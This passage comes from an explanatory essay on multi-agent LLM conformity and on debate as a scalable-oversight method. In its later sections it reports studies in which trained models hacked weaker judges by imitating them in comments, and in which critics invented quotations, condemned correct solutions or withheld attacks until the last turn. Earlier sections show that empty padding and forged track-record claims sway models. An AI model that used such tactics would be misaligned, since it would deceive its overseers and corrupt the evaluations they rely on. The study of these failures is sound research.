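By this measure, the peers' influence did more good than harm, but their answers without the reasoning were enough to produce that advantage. Adding the reasoning made agents 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to adopt a peer's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Palod and colleagues' phrase "persuasive but not informative" describes this result better than it describes their own.

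The number of peers on each side mattered much more than their reasons did. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had answered wrongly and showed each one four peers' answers without reasoning. The share of agents that ended up with the right answer was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Reasoning did add to the pressure on agents that were right but had no peer who agreed. They adopted a wrong answer in 68% of cases after seeing only the peers' answers and in 96% after also seeing their reasoning, though there were only 98 such cases.

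On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.9% of the time after reading the reasoning and 42.2% after reconsidering alone. Majority votes did not improve, however. Over all 4,900 questions, they were right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, because the reasoning corrected 107 wrong majorities and overturned 107 right ones. Reading the reasoning also used 57% more tokens. A simple vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time.

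### One wrong answer, presented four ways

Peers' messages differ in many ways at once, so Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the presentation changed. They told a model that it had previously given the right answer to a question, then showed it one peer's wrong answer. The peer gave the answer alone, claimed it was correct, added a few sentences of empty text, or made a plausible but mistaken argument about the question. The empty text consisted of statements like "this option fits the overall context of the question" and never discussed the problem. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

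| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Mistaken argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The bare claim had no effect on GPT-4o, but the model accepted the answer more often as the text looked more like a real argument, even when the text was empty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was half as likely to adopt the answer with the empty text as with the bare claim, treating the lack of any real reason as a bad sign, as a careful reader would. The claim of correctness affected Qwen3-Plus, but the empty text had no further effect.

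All three models were more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the peer made a specific argument for it than when the peer wrote empty text, so they did respond to the text's content. But the experiment doesn't provide a likelihood ratio, because it had no matching condition in which the peer argued for a right answer.

The percentages are also far from typical, because the researchers took their cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to abandon right answers after reading its peers' reasoning. Length may account for part of the pattern, since the empty text was about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim and the mistaken argument was about 100 tokens longer than the empty text. GPT-4o had actually given the right answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, it had originally chosen the same wrong answer as the peer, which probably made that answer easier to accept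 and may explain some of the gap between GPT-4o and the other models. In a second version of the experiment with new texts, GPT-4o was only 2 percentage points more likely to adopt the peer's answer when it came with empty text than when it came alone. The mistaken argument added another 12 points, so its effect seems more robust.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled for length. They had models try to persuade each other to change their answers, and replaced the persuader's displayed thinking with other material.

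| What accompanied the persuader's message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding made the persuader more convincing by about four fifths as much as real thinking did, and repeating the conclusion worked better than either. This strongly supports treating displayed reasoning as rhetoric, at least when the audience is models of that generation. But these models didn't ignore the content entirely, since showing them another model's thinking made the persuader less convincing than showing no thinking at all, probably because that thinking often pointed to a different answer.

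### What gives a message its influence

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how a peer's message changed the probabilities that the receiving model assigned to its own earlier answer and to the peer's answer. It tested three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

For Qwen, seeing a peer's bare answer multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.8. Seeing the peer's reasoning, without the line stating the final answer, multiplied them by about 3.7. The natural logarithms of these effects are 0.59 and 1.31, so reasoning accounted for 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31), or 69%, of the influence. For Gemma, the share was 60%. Reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line, so some of this influence may come from the answer. The measurement also counts any shift towards the peer's answer, whether the reasoning was good or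 bad.

The supposed author of a response affected its influence even when the text, and therefore the argument, stayed the same. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the receiving model's own earlier response, the odds in favour of its answer rose by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

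The researchers also described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Compared with a poor record, a strong one multiplied the odds by about 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Describing the peer as a professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. In every model, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all.

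On the testimony view, it is sensible to give more weight to an agent's track record than to its rank. But the track record here was a phrase in the prompt, which a dishonest sender could also write. When the small models that Zhou and colleagues tested had to work out their peers' reliability from a history of answers, they largely ignored it.

Labels with no bearing on reliability can also affect whether a model agrees with its peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), twelve open models each faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The effect appeared even when the groups were arbitrary ones called "Blue" and "Green". When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before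 answering, the three figures fell to 6.7%, 8.1% and 5.6%, and most of the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

#### Decisions made before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues also tested when a receiver decides on its answer. They forced agents to choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing anything. Of the Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already chose the new one at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. The gap was smaller for Llama (52.4% against 35.4%) and large again for Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%).

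These agents therefore wrote much of their explanation for changing their minds after they had already changed them. If the coordinator asks an agent why the subagent's report convinced it, the reply may read like an assessment of the twelve steps but only justify a decision the agent had already made. People who treat reasoning as a by-product of computation would expect this whenever a model can reach a decision without a scratchpad.

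Agents' statements of agreement can be equally unhelpful. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. When agents were instructed to be friendly in a turn, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the peer, depending on the group of models. When they were instructed to be hostile, 10% to 19% did. Yet agents ended with the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. These questions have no right answers, so the results don't show whether the newer models were too stubborn. They suggest that a coordinator counting expressions of agreement would mostly be measuring the tone the agents had been told to use.

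### When three agents count as one

A majority vote corrects errors only if the agents make different ones. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one agent's being right on a question and another's being right on it. If each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of three votes has variance $\sigma^2(1+2\rho)/3$, while the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting these equal gives the number of independent voters that the three agents are worth:

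$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Three agents whose errors are uncorrelated count as three voters. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.5 voters, and if they are always right or wrong together, they count as one.

Batra and colleagues let three copies of a model discuss questions for twelve rounds. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the three ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, corresponding to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Copies that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters. Among groups that started in disagreement, 94% to 99% of those that talked were unanimous by the last round, compared with about 36% of those that did not.

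This loss of independence needn't be harmful, since the agents could be persuading each other of the truth. But after three rounds of discussion, the majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the first vote for Qwen and Gemma, and the gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they reconsidered alone. Discussion mostly spread the existing majority view. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

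### Resistance and receptivity

An agent in a discussion has to keep a right answer when its peers are wrong and give up a wrong one when they are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both abilities. Resistance is the share of its right answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one. The researchers wrote the peers' messages themselves and tested 23 open models on three sets of questions.

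| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

Models went along with their peers more when they were less able to check for themselves, whether the peers were right or wrong. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models gave in to wrong peers less in subjects they knew better, with a correlation of −0.92.

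On MMLU, models adopted their peers' wrong answer 22.8% of the time when the peers simply stated it, 24.9% when they added a one-line reason and 18.6% when they said they were certain. Unexpectedly, most of these models were less likely to follow peers that claimed certainty, whereas the people in Park and colleagues' study found fewer faults in confident reasoning.

#### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

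Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and concluded that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. When six scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. Hao and colleagues found the opposite. Among changes for which seeing peers' answers was enough, GPT-4o made 349 corrections and 295 new errors. Corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight combinations of model and question set tested, though the difference was clear only in the largest sample.

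Much of the disagreement comes from how often a right agent stands alone. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, every right agent with wrong peers faced six who all gave the same wrong answer. In a natural discussion, a right agent is rarely alone, because when one copy of a model gets a question right, other copies usually do too. Of the 1,466 right agents that Hao and colleagues followed, 768 had three of their four peers agreeing with them and only 98 had none. After seeing their peers' answers, those 98 adopted a wrong answer 68% of the time, while wrong agents with no support and at least one right peer adopted the right answer 60% of the time. For right agents that stand alone, then, the results of the two experiments point in the same direction.

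Qu and colleagues also measured both effects against a mixed group of six peers, in which three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Compared with that group, errors rose by 47 points when all the peers were wrong, and corrections rose by 19 when all were right. But the right answer already had three supporters in the mixed group, so the change to six right peers was smaller than the change to six wrong ones. The researchers point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that peers who give no reasons may be better at raising doubts than at helping a model solve a problem.

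The larger models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment also faced scripted, unanimous peers, and they were easier to correct than to mislead on all three sets of questions. On MMLU, they gave up 25% of their right answers and corrected 60% of their wrong ones. There seems to be no general rule about whether models are easier to correct or to mislead.

#### Remedies that trade one for the other

Researchers have proposed instructions to stop models from giving in to wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested four published methods and one of their own, all of which require an immediate answer, and found that gains in resistance came with losses in receptivity. When they plotted one against the other, the methods fell close to a straight line. The strongest published method, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Their own method, which told the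 model to judge the question on its merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

If a lost correction is as bad as a new error, Reflection is worthwhile only if the model is right in at least two thirds of the cases where it disagrees with its unanimous peers and one side is right. A strong agent among weak ones might meet that condition, but an ordinary agent facing several equally good peers probably won't.

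Other experiments found similar trade-offs. Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to follow their peers not to change an answer merely because others disagreed. Both harmful and helpful changes became rarer, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider after seeing their peers' responses. This reduced errors from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers were unanimously wrong, but it also reduced corrections from 52.7% to 33.4% when the peers were unanimously right.

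Hussain and Nielbo found one exception to this trade-off, which was letting the models reason step by step before answering, with the peers' answers in view. In 20 MMLU subjects where a person can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. It made no clear difference in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where these models were right only 37% of the time, it raised one measure and lowered the other, as the other methods did.

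The researchers think a model cannot tell right peers from wrong ones from the exchange alone, so an instruction can only make it more or less likely to keep its own answer. A successful derivation, in their account, gives it new evidence about which side is right. They separated derivable subjects from recall subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the test somewhat, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

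Changing how agents talk may also help. In ordinary discussions, each agent sends its reasoning to all the others, and none has to respond to a particular point. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) added a step in which agents advise each other one to one by supporting, rebutting or refining what the other wrote. With Qwen3-30B, this raised majority accuracy by about 3.5 points over ordinary discussion. It may help because a specific objection gives the receiver a step to check. The figure doesn't show how much of the gain agents could have achieved alone with the same amount of computation.

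### Asking other agents about the time-zone report

Suppose three agents assess the time-zone diagnosis. Working alone, each accepts 80% of right diagnoses and 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. The coordinator again starts with odds of 1.5:1 that the diagnosis is right, and applies the fix only if the odds rise above 4:1.

| What the coordinator sees | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the diagnosis | Apply the fix? |
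|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept before any discussion | 8 | 12:1 | Yes |
| Two of the three accept before any discussion | 1.3 | 2:1 | No |
| All three accept after a discussion in which any dissenter joined the majority | 2.5 | 3.8:1 | No |

The coordinator in the last row can't tell whether the original vote was three to none or two to one, so it should collect the agents' verdicts before they read each other's. If the three agents were copies of one model, even the first ratio would probably be lower than 8.

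It should also have the agents look for the fault in the log and the code before they accept or reject the twelve steps. The argument view works for models that can derive or check the answer. When they can't, the evidence favours the rhetoric view, because padding, empty text and mistaken arguments have all made models more likely to accept wrong answers. Li and colleagues found that a jury of models can miss a bad step even when it has the relevant code. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's account of its work can also sway a model judge when the agent's actions are unchanged.

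If the agents still disagree after checking what they can, the coordinator can, on the testimony view, give more weight to those that have judged similar reports well. The coordinator should compile each agent's track record itself and ignore any description the agent supplies, since a few words about a strong record swayed all three models that Batra and colleagues tested.

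## Whether an opponent makes shown arguments informative

None of the agents the coordinator consulted had the job of proving the time-zone report wrong. If it gave one agent that job, the opponent might look up the order times, find a misdated order from noon and show it to the coordinator, which may never have thought to ask about noon orders. An opponent can thus supply the kind of information that the salesman hid and Milgrom's buyer had to guess.

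An opponent helps only if it discredits wrong diagnoses more often than right ones. If it discredits 80% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones, surviving its challenge has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of the diagnosis. The odds that the diagnosis is right rise from 1.5:1 to about 6.8:1, so the coordinator should apply the fix.

### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Its basic form has four steps:

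1. Two agents, usually copies of one model, receive a question and take opposing answers.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
4. The winner gains a reward at the loser's expense, and over many questions both agents learn to argue in ways that win.

The debaters can save the judge a lot of work by narrowing the dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, arranged as ten parts with ten sections of ten steps each. The opponent names the part it thinks is wrong, then the section, then the step, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument is sound, the step the opponent names will be correct.

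In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels from each picture of a handwritten digit. Two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, chose which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Someone who defends a false claim needs an answer to every challenge, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. This assumption can fail if the opponent is unable to find the flaw, or if the judge is unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

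### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the first kind of failure, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a flaw, but neither side can locate it.

Take a debater who claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent can know that the claim is false, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the rules require the opponent to say which of the ten assertions is wrong, and finding the factor could take longer than the age of the universe. If it guesses, it will usually pick a range that really is empty, and lose. Questioning the dishonest debater won't help, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. (Here the opponent could show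 the judge the test, but a model may have good grounds for thinking an argument wrong and no proof that fits into a debate.)

The judge has no good rule for such cases. If it sides with the defender whenever the opponent can't name the flaw, it will accept obfuscated arguments, but if it sides with the opponent whenever the opponent insists there is a flaw somewhere, it will reject long honest arguments.

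Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to name a false one. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat the procedure on that claim until they reach a claim the judge can check.

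In the example, an estimator that thinks one of the ten ranges contains a factor can assign a 90% chance to each assertion that a range has no factor. To gain, the prover must find a range where 90% is the wrong estimate, and it can't do this reliably without knowing where the factor is. Ten estimates of 90% are also consistent with one range containing a factor, so the judge has no reason to accept that the number is prime.

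Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent if the honest argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. A proof in which 1,000 independent steps must all hold is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%.

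The theory assumes that both players play well, but trained models may not. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning and tasks with checkable answers to build what they describe as the first complete version of the procedure. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Debate with and without a hidden text

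Early experiments gave debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes the usual design, in which the judge hasn't read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the debaters have and can show verified quotations from it. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an answer that is right half the time. One AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 60%. Short debates failed to help people in 2022, but debate beat consultancy with human debaters in 2023 and with model debaters in 2024. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then showed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training the debaters made judges more accurate. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the gains were small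 or absent, and debate often did no better than letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from quotations that gave the judge facts it lacked, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

Most newer experiments hide nothing from the judge and instead rely on debaters that know more or reason better than the judge does. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement in each pair and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose the statement they thought was true, read the debate and chose again.

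The study collected 507 human judgments in five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debate group's gain probably overstates the effect, because the group's initial accuracy was unusually low. It had 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, while random guessing would have produced about 46. Another group read debates and then discussed them with each other. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, but that rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across the two groups, people who had just read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. A verdict with that accuracy has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and would raise the coordinator's odds from 1.5:1 to 2.4:1, well short of 4:1.

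Judges were more accurate when they were confident. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, a ratio of 2.8 right verdicts to each wrong one, which would put the coordinator just past its threshold. A confidence-weighted vote combining several people's verdicts was right 65.3% of the time, and discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Results for model judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not told them what to believe beforehand.

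| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon correct answers. Gemma, the smallest, ended up doing about as well as guessing. In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate then lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, though the model may have been following its instructions.

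Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when the judge must revise a belief. This fits the hidden-text experiments and would explain why people gained more than models. It doesn't explain Gemma's losses, which seem to have occurred because Gemma couldn't judge reliably between two capable advocates.

### A critic that is better than the judge

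Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what distinguishes judges that benefit from debate. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. In both conditions, the judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

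They measured the judge with macro-F1, a score that averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The critic raised this score substantially in three of five pairings of debater and judge:

- 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge;
- 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge;
- 14.0 points for Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

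The other two pairings, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, showed no clear effect. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones hardly changed. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the extra text alone can't explain it.

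The researchers' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 for all eight pairings, including the original five.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution defended, no critic | Critic's opening only | Critic and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
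| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

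Rebuttals added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique. In the three pairings that had benefited in May, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. On mathematics, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after seeing the solution alone. The update counts the gpt-oss pairing on mathematics as a success for debate because the critic raised the judge's score from 68.2 to 74.6. But the judge scored 75.0 from the solution alone, so the critic only reversed most of the drop caused by the defence. Compared with the solution alone, debate clearly helped in four of the eight pairings.

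#### Does the judge check the critic?

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In the two unsuccessful pairings from May, the critic was about as good as the judge. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked anything out for themselves. Judges in the successful pairings nearly always had. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

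The researchers cautiously offer this explanation as a hypothesis supported by five pairings. The experiments can't distinguish it from differences in general ability. The two conditions were also always met or unmet together, so the data don't show whether one alone would be enough.

The June update casts more doubt on the judges' checking. The stronger Qwen judge, which had appeared to verify nearly every solution, did well when the critic was right (a recall of 87.5%) but badly when the critic was wrong (46.6%). Some of the gap must come from question difficulty, since a good critic tends to be wrong on the harder questions. Even so, the researchers suspect that judges were often "rubber stamping" the critic, which a judge can do even while going through the steps of checking.

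In this experiment, following the critic was mostly safe. Its errors were usually approvals of wrong solutions, and it rarely invented a flaw in a correct one. It had no incentive to invent flaws, because it was allowed to agree and wasn't rewarded for winning. A commenter on the update, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this is a grader with extra steps and not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their version isn't adversarial.

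### Critics that learn to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method, its original purpose. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in whatever assigns the rewards. The researchers gave mathematics problems to a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution and earned a larger reward the more of the judge's eight votes went against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

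Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge could still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level.

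Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3% accuracy, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. The gap between the two peaks is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation overstates its certainty. The stability matters more because debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where nobody could tell that accuracy had peaked and stop training in time.

The critic tried to fool the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post about the paper that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with a limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and announced catastrophic flaws in capital letters.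 Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the model's first answer. The critic's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible, and they compare it to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth. This makes sense for a developer who wants a better model, but a coordinator that reads critiques to decide about a report has to act on what the critic writes.

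Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that a critic can lead a judge to reject correct solutions. They used easier mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as both debaters and a much weaker Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first called the solution correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The researchers blame the rules, under which the critic was never rewarded for honesty and always spoke last.

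The proposer's solutions nevertheless became more accurate, and improved more than they did with consultancy. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones rejects most correct solutions, but it still rewards accuracy because it is more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. The results come from a single random seed, so another run might have gone differently.

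The critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment also spoke last and gained only by attacking. Their judge may have remained accurate because of the word limit, the stronger models or the harder problems, but no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

#### Does it matter how good the critic is at winning?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) studied the same question without training any models. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On programming tasks, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy.

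Picking the most damaging critique, rather than a typical one, made no measurable difference, though Arcadia Alignment warns that its method could not detect small effects. This result seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that a model in training can learn a trick that works on every problem, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Selecting among 50 solutions to one problem gives such tricks less chance to spread.

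The effect of rebuttals depends just as much on the setting. They made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, or in Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the standard judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, a rebuttal helped a good deal. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, rebuttals raised accuracy on programming tasks and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean. A rebuttal may be most useful when the judge can't recognize a bad critique without help. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge was easily swayed.

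### Letting the debaters change their minds

Debate normally requires each agent to argue its assigned side, whatever its own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this affects how persuasive the agents are. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as judge.

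Debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder, but only in the sense of arguing against one's own view. The questions had no right answers, and a debater that sincerely believes something false may be just as persuasive as one that believes the truth. Persuasiveness is therefore evidence about the answer only as far as the debater's beliefs are accurate. However, a model that compared the arguments directly rated those against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance, so a receiver that rewarded polish would have favoured the side the debater didn't believe.

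Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop the requirement to hold a position. Two models start with different answers. In each round, both look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement turns, and then either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange. If one of the two starting answers is always right, the judge's accuracy is approximately

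$$P(\text{both end up right}) + q \times P(\text{they still disagree})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In a standard debate nobody may concede, so the first term is zero and everything depends on $q$. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with standard debate. The second figure is about what a judge would score by tossing a coin between the two answers.

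This procedure leaves the hard part of the work to the debaters instead of the judge. A judge too weak to settle the dispute benefits as long as the debaters tend to converge on the truth. If they converge on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge will usually accept it. Errors often spread this way in group discussions among models, although here there are only two agents and no majority to join.

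Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and argue that dishonest models would also defeat debate. That may be true if both models are dishonest and work together. But if only one is dishonest, debate gives the honest model a reason to expose it, while a procedure that aims at agreement encourages the honest model to concede.

### What an opponent adds on each view

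On the testimony view, an opponent is another speaker whose reliability the receiver has to know. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's, so the judge did about as well as if it had adopted the critic's verdict. A coordinator that knew the critic's record on similar reports could adopt the verdict directly, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the critic were no better than the coordinator.

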